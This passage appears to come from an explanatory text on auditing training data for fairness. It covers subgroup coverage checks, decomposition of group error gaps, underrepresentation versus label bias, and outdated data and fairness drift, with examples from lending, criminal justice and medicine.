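| Women 60 and over | 40 | 35 | 37 | 8 |
| Men under 30 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Men 30–59 | 65 | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| Men 60 and over | 32 | 31 | 30 | 12 |

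The auditor starts with single attributes. All nine categories pass, since the smallest, the west, has 163 applicants. There are 26 ways to combine two attributes, and only people aged 60 and over in the west fall short, with 20. The auditor doesn't need to check men and women separately within that group, since adding a condition can't raise the count. Of the other 22 combinations of all three attributes, only women under 30 in the east fall short, with 12. The dataset therefore has two maximal uncovered patterns, "60 and over in the west" and "women under 30 in the east".

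Ten more older applicants from the west would cover the first pattern. But there would still be fewer than 30 older men and fewer than 30 older women there, so two narrower patterns would replace it on the list. Covering all 24 full combinations would take 58 more applicants. The auditor has to decide how fine a breakdown is worth collecting data for, and Asudeh and colleagues let the user set the number of conditions to cover. Their algorithm then chooses what to collect by repeatedly picking the combination that fills the most gaps.

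This example has only 60 possible patterns, including the one with no conditions. Ten attributes with five values each would produce about 60 million, so an auditor needs an efficient search. Someone who knows the subject must also review the results, because some gaps are harmless. Few teenagers have graduate degrees, for example, so a lender doesn't need more records of teenagers who do.

The method doesn't determine the threshold. Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30 records, and advice from survey research to have at least 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup. Those figures are suitable for estimating an average, but a model may need many more records. If 3% of borrowers default, 30 records will contain about one default.

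The researchers tested the rule on COMPAS data about 6,889 people. They trained a model to predict whether someone had reoffended, and they inferred the correct answers from the number of earlier offences. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women for testing and included between 0 and 80 of the others in the training data. When they included none, the model was right about fewer than half of the women in the test, although its overall accuracy was 76%. Accuracy for Hispanic women rose as the researchers added more of them, and the improvement slowed at around 40. This is weak support for the rule because a different result for just one woman in the test would change the accuracy for Hispanic women by five percentage points.

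A threshold that suits one group may not suit another. When the researchers left women in the category "other races" out of the data, the model's accuracy for those women was 39%. When they left out men in that category instead, its accuracy for those men was 59%. They attribute the difference to the men resembling the people still in the data more than the women did.

Even with a threshold of only 10 records, the COMPAS data had 65 maximal uncovered patterns across sex, age, race and marital status, although each category met the threshold on its own. The data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times. A model that relied on those two records could rate every widowed Hispanic defendant as high risk.

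### Whether more records would help

A coverage check shows where data are scarce, but scarcity may not be the reason a model does badly for a group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. *Noise* is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available features. *Bias*, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in auditing, is the error that comes from using a type of model that can't fit the group's pattern, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. *Variance* is the error that arises because a model trained on a different sample of the same size would have made different predictions. The gap between groups A and B is then:

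error gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|

For example, group A might have an error of 12%, made up of 8 points of noise, 1 of bias and 3 of variance. Group B might have an error of 22%, with 10 points of noise, 1 of bias and 11 of variance. Variance then accounts for 8 of the 10 points between them, so more records from B could remove most of the gap. (For yes-or-no predictions the terms carry weights, because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck where a stable one would be wrong.)

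The remedy depends on whether the gap in error between groups comes from variance, bias or noise. More records reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. Reducing noise requires better features, as it does for people with thin credit files. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their expected errors only by using new information or by predicting less accurately than the existing features allow.

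An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples. Noise and bias are harder to measure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that both are defined by comparison with the best possible model for the task, which nobody normally has.

Chen and colleagues therefore use *learning curves*. They train the model on larger and larger portions of the data and record each group's error. The results usually follow a curve of this form, where *n* is the number of records:

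error = α*n*<sup>−β</sup> + δ

The first term shrinks as records accumulate, at a rate that depends on β. The second, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, from noise and any remaining bias. Suppose a model has an error of 20% for a group with 400 records. If the group's curve is 2/√*n* + 0.10, the error will fall to 15% with 1,600 records and 12% with 10,000. If it is 0.4/√*n* + 0.18, the error will fall only to 19% and 18.4%. The lender should collect more records in the first case and look for better features in the second. However, δ is hard to estimate from small samples because the first term dominates the part of the curve the auditor can observe.

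Chen and colleagues tried this on Adult, a US census dataset of 32,561 people used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the difference between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. The fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

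A study that used clinical notes from 25,879 intensive care patients to predict deaths in hospital shows that a small group does not always get the worst predictions. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates but very different error rates. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnic group, so a hospital looking for useful new data could start with cancer patients.

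### Does adding a group's data make a model fairer?

People often propose collecting more data about a disadvantaged group as a way to make a model fairer. The argument has several steps:

1. The training data contain few records from the group.
2. This shortage is why the model makes more errors on the group.
3. The new records will be correctly labelled, informative and similar to the people the model will serve.
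4. The new records will reduce the group's errors by more than they reduce everyone else's.
5. Adding them will therefore narrow the gap.

The first premise is easy to check by counting records, and it can hold without the second, as it did for the Hispanic patients in intensive care. Blattner and Nelson's credit files are a problem for the third, because collecting more files with little credit history would not add information to each file. The fourth is easy to overlook, but if extra records improve predictions equally for both groups, the gap between them stays the same.

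The best-known evidence for the argument comes from chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept the training set the same size and varied the proportion of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. They used the same number of images of each disease for men and women, so that differences in disease rates could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 different splits of the data.

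Models trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. Even when the underrepresented sex made up 25% of the training data, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference for men between a balanced model and one trained only on men, or for women between a balanced model and one trained only on women. The results held for three types of neural network and for a second collection of X-rays. The researchers attribute them to differences in anatomy, which change the images.

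### Removing records and flipping labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared a shortage of records with label bias. They used seven datasets, one of which had two protected attributes, giving eight pairs of dataset and attribute. In one experiment they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test sets unaltered because the same false labels there would have hidden the damage. They trained each model ten times.

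The table gives the average equal opportunity gap in each experiment. The figures for the tabular datasets come from logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and those for the two image datasets come from neural networks.

| Dataset (attribute) | Positive outcome | No change | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | High income | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
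| Adult (marital status) | High income | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS (race) | No new offence | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime (race) | Low local crime rate | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables (race) | Employed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German (age) | Good credit risk | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH chest X-rays (gender) | Disease present | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
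| Fitzpatrick17k (skin type) | Skin tumour present | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing the whole group produced a statistically significant increase in only two rows, Adult (gender) and the chest X-rays. On Adult, removing 80% of the women made almost no difference. About a third of the people in that dataset are women, so well over a thousand remained in the training data, which may have been enough.

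In the marital-status row, the gap shrank when the researchers removed all the unmarried people. About 45% of married people in the data had high incomes, compared with 7% of unmarried people. A model trained only on married people probably predicts high incomes more often, so it would identify more of the few unmarried people with high incomes.

Flipping 20% of the positive labels widened the gap significantly in four rows, namely both Adult rows, the chest X-rays and the skin images. Flipping all of them usually widened it far more. The COMPAS gap ended slightly smaller than it began, but only because the model got worse for both groups. The true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The features in the COMPAS data are weak proxies for race, so false labels in one group lowered the rate for both. Adult has strong proxies for sex,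 and there the false labels cut women's true positive rate from 53% to 5%, while men's stayed at about 60%.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that people overemphasise underrepresentation in training data and that label bias matters more. Their experiments support this for the datasets they used, with some qualifications. Removing 80% of a group and flipping 20% of its labels can't be measured on a common scale, so which does more harm in practice depends on how often each occurs. The test sets were random samples of the original data, so they kept any errors in its labels. Removal also looked more serious with other models and measures. With a random forest, a more flexible type of model, removing all the women from Adult raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.30. On the skin images, removing dark-skinned patients did not significantly change the equal opportunity gap, but it opened a small gap in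 balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

### Can leaving a group out be better?

The paper also claims, more surprisingly, that when a group's labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. The reasoning is plausible. If the model can learn the task from other people's correct labels, the group's false labels can only mislead it.

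To test the claim, the researchers flipped 20% of the group's positive labels and compared the gap when they left the group out with the gap when they kept it in. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight pairs. That alone is not strong evidence, because eight coin tosses produce at least six heads about one time in seven. Most of the differences were also small compared with the variation between training runs. Leaving the group out reduced the gap by 0.11 on Crime and 0.09 on German, each with a standard deviation of 0.17.

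The reduction was larger than one standard deviation only for Adult (marital status), at 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.06. But omission also reduced that gap by 0.07 when the labels were correct, so biased labels explain only part of the benefit. The experiments make it reasonable to check a group's labels before adding more of its records, but they don't show that omission is generally better. A developer who suspects false labels can try to correct them instead.

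Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups mainly for testing, because developers can't reliably tell how a model treats those groups without testing it on such records.

### When the studies agree

The findings of Larrazabal's and Ceccon's teams are compatible on the NIH X-rays, which both used with the same type of neural network, even though the teams seem to disagree. When Ceccon and colleagues removed all the women from the training data, the true positive rate for women fell from 44% to 39%, while the rate for men barely changed. Larrazabal and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. They emphasised that the loss was consistent, while Ceccon and colleagues emphasised that it was small compared with the effect of false labels. The designs also differed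 in that Larrazabal and colleagues replaced men with women, so each sex's share and count changed together, whereas Ceccon and colleagues removed women and kept all the men.

A shortage of data about a group does the most harm when the model can't apply what it learned about other people to that group. This can happen because the inputs look different, as with images of male and female chests, or because the same inputs mean different things. Suppose that among applicants with a certain income and level of debt, 60% of group A and 80% of group B repay. If 90% of these applicants belong to A, a model that can't distinguish the groups will give all of them a 62% chance of repaying. If the groups are equal in size, it will give them 70%. A lender that requires 65% would reject everyone in the unbalanced case, including the applicants in B, 80% of whom would repay. Adding more records in the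 same proportions would not change the estimate, so here a group's low share of the data matters even when the group has many records. The proportions would not affect the estimate if both groups repaid at the same rate.

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, unequal group sizes alone create a gap that grows at least in proportion to the imbalance. One condition is that members of the smaller group have a sufficiently higher chance of a positive outcome than other people with the same features. By contrast, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated data with no other bias and found that randomly removing members of one group had no effect on fairness measures except in degenerate cases.

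In speech recognition, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that balancing the training data often narrows gaps between genders, ages and accents. An accent changes the sound that the model receives, much as anatomy changes an X-ray. The survey also warns that developers lose useful information when they balance the data by discarding recordings of the larger group.

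The results from intensive care are less encouraging. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) describes models that started with data from 1,000 patients at one hospital, then added data from patients at other hospitals. For nearly all the hospitals and patient groups studied, adding more patients did not necessarily bring larger gains. The number of patients from a group in the added data also did not predict how much that group would benefit. This bears on the third premise, since patients from another hospital may differ in ways that matter more than their ethnicity or age.

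*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found a similar problem with age groups in software that outlines structures in medical scans. Balancing the training data by case difficulty did not change the gap between age groups. Training a model on equal numbers from each age group but with biased labels made the bias worse, which is consistent with Ceccon and colleagues' results.

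### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a short summary that a developer could publish with a dataset, called a *Data Bias Profile*. It has three measures, none of which requires a separate set of correct labels:

- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- **Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. The auditor trains a model and checks how well its scores separate positive from negative cases, using the AUC. One part compares the AUC within each group. The other uses pairs from different groups, and compares how often a positive case from A outranks a negative one from B with how often a positive case from B outranks a negative one from A. The measure is the average of these two differences.
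- **Proxy strength** is the AUC of a model that predicts the protected attribute from the other features.

To test the profile, the researchers added each kind of bias separately. Each measure responded mainly to the bias it was designed for, although the separation difference barely changed on COMPAS. The profile also gave some indication of whether deleting a proxy would help. Deleting the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness in Adult, where the profile showed strong proxies (marital status), but made almost no difference in Folktables, where the proxies were weak.

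The researchers present the profile as a prototype and set no thresholds for when a value is too high. Another weakness is that the representation difference ignores the number of records. The lender with 100,000 customers over 75 would get 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while the clinic with 60 photographs of dark skin would get 0.40.

A high separation difference could mean that a group's labels are wrong or that its outcomes are harder to predict, as they are for people with thin credit files. Labels can also be wrong when the separation difference is low. In the experiments, the chance that a label was flipped depended only on the person's group and original label, so the false labels made the group's outcomes harder to predict. But real errors often follow a pattern that a model can learn, and when a model reproduces doctors' missed diagnoses exactly, as in the earlier example, the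 separation difference is zero.

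## Data that no longer describes the present

Suppose a lender has complete and correct records from ten years ago, which show that 20% of borrowers in group A and 40% in group B defaulted. Today the rates are 20% and 25%. Applicants' incomes and debts look the same as before, but many people in group B now have steadier jobs, which the application form doesn't ask about. A model calibrated on the old records still predicts the right default rate for group A, but in group B it predicts 40 defaults for every 25 that occur, which is 60% too many.

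An X-ray from 1995 still shows what a broken wrist looks like, but other data can go out of date within weeks. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) cite a sepsis detection model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, when hospitals' patients and their symptoms changed suddenly. The model had to be switched off for a time.

Outdated data are unfair, and not just inaccurate, if the resulting errors harm some groups more than others. Comparing the size of the errors isn't enough to tell whether they do. Suppose default rates had instead fallen by the same proportion in both groups, from 20% to 12.5% in A and from 40% to 25% in B. The model would overpredict risk by 60% in both groups. But if the lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, a typical applicant from A, with a prediction of 20%, still gets a loan. A typical applicant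 from B, with a prediction of 40%, is rejected even though their true risk of 25% is below the cutoff.

### What can change

The people in the data may change. In *demographic shift*, the groups' shares change but nothing changes within each group. If a model's error rate is 10% for group A and 20% for group B, and B grows from 10% of applicants to 40%, the overall error rate rises from 11% to 14% even though the model is as accurate as before for each group. In *covariate shift*, the mix of features changes but people with the same features have the same outcomes as before. A lender that launches a phone app may attract younger applicants, and its model may have been trained on few people like them.

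The outcome a model predicts, such as loan default, may become more or less common, which statisticians call *prior probability shift* or *label shift*. Strictly, these terms apply only when defaulters and repayers each still resemble their earlier counterparts and only their proportions change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study cases where the proportions change by different amounts in different groups.

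The relationship between features and outcomes may also change, which is often called *concept shift*. This happened in the opening example, where people in group B with the same income and debts as before became safer borrowers. In medicine, a disease may start to cause different symptoms without becoming more common. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) calls this *presentation shift*, and uses the same terms for differences between groups at one point in time.

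The type of change determines which fairness measures will reveal it. Under label shift, Asiaee and Aryan prove that each group's true and false positive rates stay fixed, while its selection rate and precision can move:

selection rate = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

Suppose a model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. In group A, where 80% repay, it approves 68% of applicants. If the share who repay in group B rises from 60% to 75%, the group's approval rate rises from 56% to 65%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.82 to 0.96 without any change to the model.

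The equal opportunity gap is zero throughout. Asiaee and Aryan see this stability as an advantage of measures based on error rates, since a model that passes before the shift will also pass afterwards. For an auditor looking for outdated data it is a weakness, because the gap doesn't change when the shift makes the data outdated. The model's predicted probabilities are now too high for group B. When the group's default rate falls from 40% to 25%, the odds of default halve for each of its members, so a prediction of 45% should now be 29%. With a limit of 30%, the lender would wrongly reject everyone in B whose prediction was between 30% and 46%.

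### A model trained on an earlier generation

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model trained on one generation works for the next. It uses a long-running study of 1,057 people from a representative sample of Chicago children in the mid-1990s. The older cohort was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger one in the mid-1990s. The data include arrest records from age 17 to 24 for everyone, and other characteristics measured at about the same ages in both cohorts.

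They trained models on the older cohort to predict whether police would arrest someone between those ages. One version used six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. Another used 35 features. The main results come from logistic regression with the six factors and lasso regression with the 35 features. Lasso is a variant that limits how closely a model fits quirks of its training data.

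To check calibration, the researchers fitted a straight line through zero:

actual arrest rate = slope × predicted arrest rate

A slope of 1 means that predictions are right on average. The two models had slopes of 0.97 and 0.99 for the older cohort, but 0.53 and 0.64 for the younger one. With a slope of 0.53, a predicted risk of 40% corresponds to an actual rate of about 21%. The overprediction is 1/slope − 1, so the first model overpredicted the younger cohort's risk by 89% and the second by 56%. The slope alone gives the average error only because the line was fitted without an intercept.

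An auditor who looked only at the AUC could have missed the problem, because the AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are too high. For the model with 35 features, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.730 in the older cohort to 0.712 in the younger one.

The overprediction appeared in all three racial and ethnic groups examined: Black people, Latinos, and a combined group of white and other people. With the short list of features, the slopes ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, equivalent to overpredictions from 122% down to 67%. Montana and colleagues conclude that this *cohort bias* is distinct from racial bias, since it occurs between people of the same race born about a decade apart. The two biases could still add up if the error is larger for some racial groups, but samples of 242 to 424 people, each split between two cohorts, are too small to show whether it is.

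Tools used in court often sort people into risk levels, so the researchers also checked the rankings. They ranked the younger cohort with a model trained on the older cohort and with one trained on the younger cohort. On average, only 53% of the people in one model's highest-risk quarter were also in the other's, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise from training on a small sample. The researchers point out that different methods agreed better on the older cohort, with overlaps of 65% to 98%. But those models all learned from the same people, so their agreement doesn't show how much a fresh sample would have changed the rankings.

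Lowering everyone's score by the same amount, which statisticians call an *intercept adjustment*, would work if arrests had become rarer but the risk factors still had the same effects. The researchers checked this by comparing the coefficients, the weights a model gives each feature, in models trained on each cohort. The intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70, but other coefficients changed too. The coefficient for having a single caregiver rose from 0.16 to 0.68. The one for having a first-generation immigrant caregiver went from −0.50 to 0.45, so this feature lowered the predicted risk in the older cohort but raised it in the younger one. Which coefficients changed depended on the features included, so the individual figures matter less than the general instability.

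Other remedies also fell short. Adding arrests at 17 or 18 as a feature, and predicting arrests from 19 to 24, raised the slopes only to 0.60 and 0.74. Restricting the test to people with very low self-control didn't remove the error, and neither did adding more neighbourhood data or leaving out drug arrests.

The likely cause is that the main types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two thirds from the 1990s. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the difference between cohorts about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing, so the meaning of the label had changed along with the behaviour it was supposed to measure. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) found in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* that differences in the cohorts' childhood circumstances did not explain the gap. Sampson adds in Vital City, a policy journal, that arrest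 rates fell most among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor black youth. An outdated tool could therefore overstate their risk by the most percentage points.

The study covers one city and a sample of the general population, whereas courts assess people who have already been arrested. The direction of the error also depends on the period. A model trained while arrests were falling would underpredict them during a rise, and some of the downward trends have since stopped or reversed.

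### The Adult dataset and its replacement

Researchers who develop fairness methods often test them on old data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles published between 2014 and June 2021. The most popular dataset was Adult, the census dataset used in several experiments described above, with 118 uses. COMPAS had 81 and German Credit had 35. The German Credit records date from 1973 to 1975, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021).

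In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the Adult dataset to a 1994 supplement to the US Current Population Survey. They consider its $50,000 income threshold a more serious fault than its age. In 1994 that threshold was the 76th percentile of individual income overall, but the 88th among black people and the 89th among women. A model that predicted an income below the threshold for every woman would therefore be right nearly nine times in ten. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for black people and 92.7% for women, so it appeared to serve the lower-earning groups better.

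To test how much the income threshold mattered, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey with exact incomes and moved the threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000. Both the size of the gaps between groups and the accuracy lost by removing them changed substantially. Equalising selection rates or true positive rates reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A method that loses little accuracy on Adult may therefore lose much more on other datasets.

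"Retiring Adult" introduced replacement datasets from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey, along with a software package called Folktables. The five tasks cover income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time, and each is available for every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can stand in for Adult, but the threshold no longer marks as high a relative income, since about 25% of people in Adult earn more than that, compared with 37% in the 2018 data.

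To test the effect of outdated data, Ding and colleagues trained income models on 2014 data and applied them to each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in selection rates between racial groups barely changed. The results were much less predictable when a model trained on one state was applied to another, and equal selection rates could become unequal.

Two differences help explain the contrast with Chicago. Four ordinary years brought much less change than the collapse in arrests did, and selection rates depend only on the model and the features, not on what happens to people afterwards. In the opening example, group B's default rate fell while its features stayed the same, so the selection-rate gap would not have moved. A stable gap is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are still right.

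Adult is still in use. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tests its method on Adult and COMPAS as well as the newer income data. Using the older datasets is defensible for comparing a new method with earlier ones, but the results provide little evidence of how the method would perform on people today.

### Replacing an old set of heart-risk equations

Doctors in the United States have used the Pooled Cohort Equations, introduced in 2013, to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke when deciding whether to prescribe drugs such as statins. The equations drew partly on the Framingham Heart Study, whose participants were already adults in 1948. *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations* (Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues, 2018) revised them with newer data on 26,689 people and better statistical methods, and found that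 the originals overestimated risk by an average of 20%. Healio (2018), a medical news site, reported that the originals also gave extremely high or low estimates for 33% of eligible black adults, and that the old studies had included too few black people. The data were outdated and insufficient, so part of the error would have remained even if nothing had changed since 1948.

*Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026) reports that US guidelines replaced the equations in 2026 with a set called PREVENT. PREVENT draws on records of more than three million adults from 1992 to 2022. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) reports that PREVENT's estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower than the older equations' for the same patient, and that PREVENT is better calibrated in all demographic subgroups.

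The guideline lowered the treatment thresholds at the same time. A patient with an estimated risk of 6% under the old equations might now get 3% to 3.6% under PREVENT. If the threshold had stayed at 5%, that patient would no longer qualify for treatment, although nothing about the patient had changed. About as many adults qualify for a discussion of statins at 3% under PREVENT as did at 5% under the old equations. A developer who updates a model should therefore also review any threshold chosen for the old scores.

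Newer data did not remove the gaps in accuracy between groups. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested PREVENT on 361,778 patients in northern California. It outperformed the old equations for every racial and ethnic group, but it overpredicted heart attack and stroke for Asian patients (calibration slope 0.86) and underpredicted them for black patients (1.21). The single figure for Asian patients also hid differences between subgroups, with slopes of 0.71 for Filipino patients and 1.01 for Indian patients.

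*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 542,848 adults in southern California. Predicted risk was 18% above the observed rate for Asian adults and 39% above it for Korean adults, but 16% below it for white adults. Asian people made up about 3% of the data behind PREVENT, which may partly explain the pattern.

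Equations based on recent data from one country can also be inaccurate in another. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (2026) found that among men in China, the old equations overestimated risk by 34.9% and PREVENT underestimated it by 29.4%.

### Gaps that change while a model is in use

A model that treats two groups similarly when it is released can treat them differently a few years later. Davis and colleagues call this *fairness drift*. They trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals. They measured the models' performance by race and sex every three months from 2014 to 2023. The study covered 1.74 million operations.

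Accuracy declined in all three models. In the pneumonia model, it fell faster for black patients than for white patients, which widened the racial gap. The accuracy gap between men and women grew in all three models. In the pneumonia model, however, the calibration gap between men and women shrank, but only because predictions got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. An auditor of that model would have reported that the gap between the sexes was growing if they measured accuracy, and shrinking if they measured calibration.

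The researchers also tested models updated whenever overall calibration deteriorated. For readmission, six updates brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to near its original size. For pneumonia, four updates improved accuracy for both black and white patients, but the new gap between them remained. They also improved calibration more for men than for women. Men had 91% of the operations, so an update that fits the whole population will mostly fit men.

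The gap in a model's performance between two groups can reverse over time. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Childhood Stunting in Bangladesh* (2026) describes a model trained on surveys from 2007 to 2014. It performed better for urban than rural children on data from those years, but better for rural children in 2018 and 2022. By 2022 it identified only 53% of stunted children. Correcting the original gap might have made the later one worse.

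### How to check whether data are outdated

The first step is to date every source. The date on a file is not enough, because the auditor needs to know when someone recorded the features, when the outcomes occurred and when someone last changed how either was defined. The 2013 heart equations relied partly on people recruited in 1948. Some delay is unavoidable, since a dataset with ten-year outcomes must begin with people examined at least ten years ago. (Text collected from the web is harder to date, because copies of a page often carry no reliable date.)

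Next, the auditor runs a *backtest* by training a model on earlier years and testing it on later ones, separately for each group. An ordinary random split can't replace this test because it puts records from every year into both the training and test sets. In the invented example below, a lender trains a model on applicants from 2019 to 2021. Group A makes up 70% of applicants.

| Year tested | Group A: predicted / actual defaults | Group B: predicted / actual defaults | Overprediction for B | Overprediction for everyone |
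|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20% / 20% | 40% / 39% | 3% | 1% |
| 2023 | 20% / 21% | 40% / 35% | 14% | 3% |
| 2024 | 20% / 19% | 40% / 30% | 33% | 17% |
| 2025 | 20% / 20% | 40% / 25% | 60% | 21% |

In 2023 the combined figure barely shows a problem. Even the separate figures for each group are reliable only if the groups are large enough. If group B has 200 applicants a year, an observed rate of 35% has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points, so the auditor couldn't yet rule out that the true rate was still 40%. By 2024 the difference would be too large to be explained by chance.

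Conditions may also change abruptly, for instance when a new law takes effect. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for mapping such changes, recommends training a model on each period and testing it on every other period. If models trained on data from before a certain date do badly on later data, and vice versa, the auditor has found an abrupt change. The developer can then decide whether to train one model on both periods or build a separate model for each.

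Once a model is in use, *drift tests* can run automatically. Davis and colleagues used adaptive windowing, which keeps a list of recent prediction errors and checks whether the newer ones differ from the older ones by more than chance would explain. If calibration has worsened, the method raises an alert and identifies the recent records that reflect current conditions. A second test then selects the smallest adequate correction: none, the same shift for everyone, a rescaling of the predictions, or a more flexible adjustment. Their system monitored only the population as a whole, so an auditor concerned with fairness would also want a test for each group, although small groups will trigger alerts more slowly.

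Those tests need outcomes, which may take years to arrive. Under label shift, Asiaee and Aryan show that recent features alone are enough to estimate a group's new outcome rate. In the simplest version, the auditor rearranges the equation for the selection rate:

*p* = (selection rate − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the model used to approve 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group B, and it now approves 65% of the group, then the group's new repayment rate is *p* = (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 75%. The auditor can calculate this without waiting for anyone to repay. But the calculation assumes that repayers still look like past repayers and defaulters like past defaulters. In the opening example the features never changed, so the selection rate would have stayed at 56% and the calculation would have returned the old repayment rate of 60%. The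 auditor therefore has to check real outcomes eventually.

The final step is an *expiry rule*, which states in advance when the developer must stop relying on the data or test them again. Without one, models can stay in use for many years. Montana and colleagues note that from 2003 to 2020, New York City used the same tool, without updates, to predict whether defendants would miss court. By contrast, the American College of Surgeons retrains one of its surgical models every six months.

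A fixed schedule is easy to enforce but can miss a sudden change, so a sensible rule also requires retesting when certain events occur. The lender might retest every year, and also whenever unemployment jumps or predicted defaults in any group exceed actual ones by 25%. The yearly interval and the 25% threshold are matters of judgement. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) lists among its unresolved questions whether and when a hospital should pause a tool because the tool's fairness has changed. The answer depends partly on what would replace the tool, since doctors and judges may also rely on outdated experience.

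### Is newer data fairer?

A model trained on recent records should make fewer errors caused by change, because those records describe the people it will serve. The Chicago study supports this where conditions have changed a lot. The remaining errors may still be unequal, though. Ding and colleagues compared a model trained on their reconstruction of the 1994 Adult data with one trained on 1.6 million records from 2018. The gap in true positive rates between white and black people was 11.5 percentage points in the 1994 data and 14.8 points in the 2018 data. These figures don't prove that the newer data made the model less fair, because the two surveys differ and the $50,000 income threshold was worth less by 2018. But a larger and more recent dataset can still produce a wide gap, and accurate new data will also reflect current inequality.

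Recent data are also scarcer, which matters most for small groups. Davis and colleagues studied more than a million people but could compare only black and white patients by race, because the other groups became too small when divided into three-month periods. If the lender used only its 200 applicants from group B in 2025, its estimate of the group's default rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is much better than using old records that are wrong by 15 points. But if the true rate had fallen by only 2 points, a large set of old records would probably give the better estimate.

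A compromise is to keep the old records but give them less weight. Montana and colleagues suggest weights that shrink steadily with age, though they say the method still needs testing. If a record's weight halved every two years, for example, one from six years ago would count for an eighth as much as a new one. The lender could choose the rate by backtesting, and might need a slower rate for small groups than for large ones.

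### When decisions shape the next dataset

New data may also preserve the old model's errors. In a *feedback loop*, decisions based on a model affect the records that developers use to train its successor. Suppose the lender in the opening example relies on its outdated prediction of 40% for group B and rejects most of the group. It never learns that these people would now default only 25% of the time. Next year's file is recent but contains almost no evidence about them, and a backtest on the lender's own loans lacks the same evidence. As with other selective labels, the lender could collect it by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally reject.

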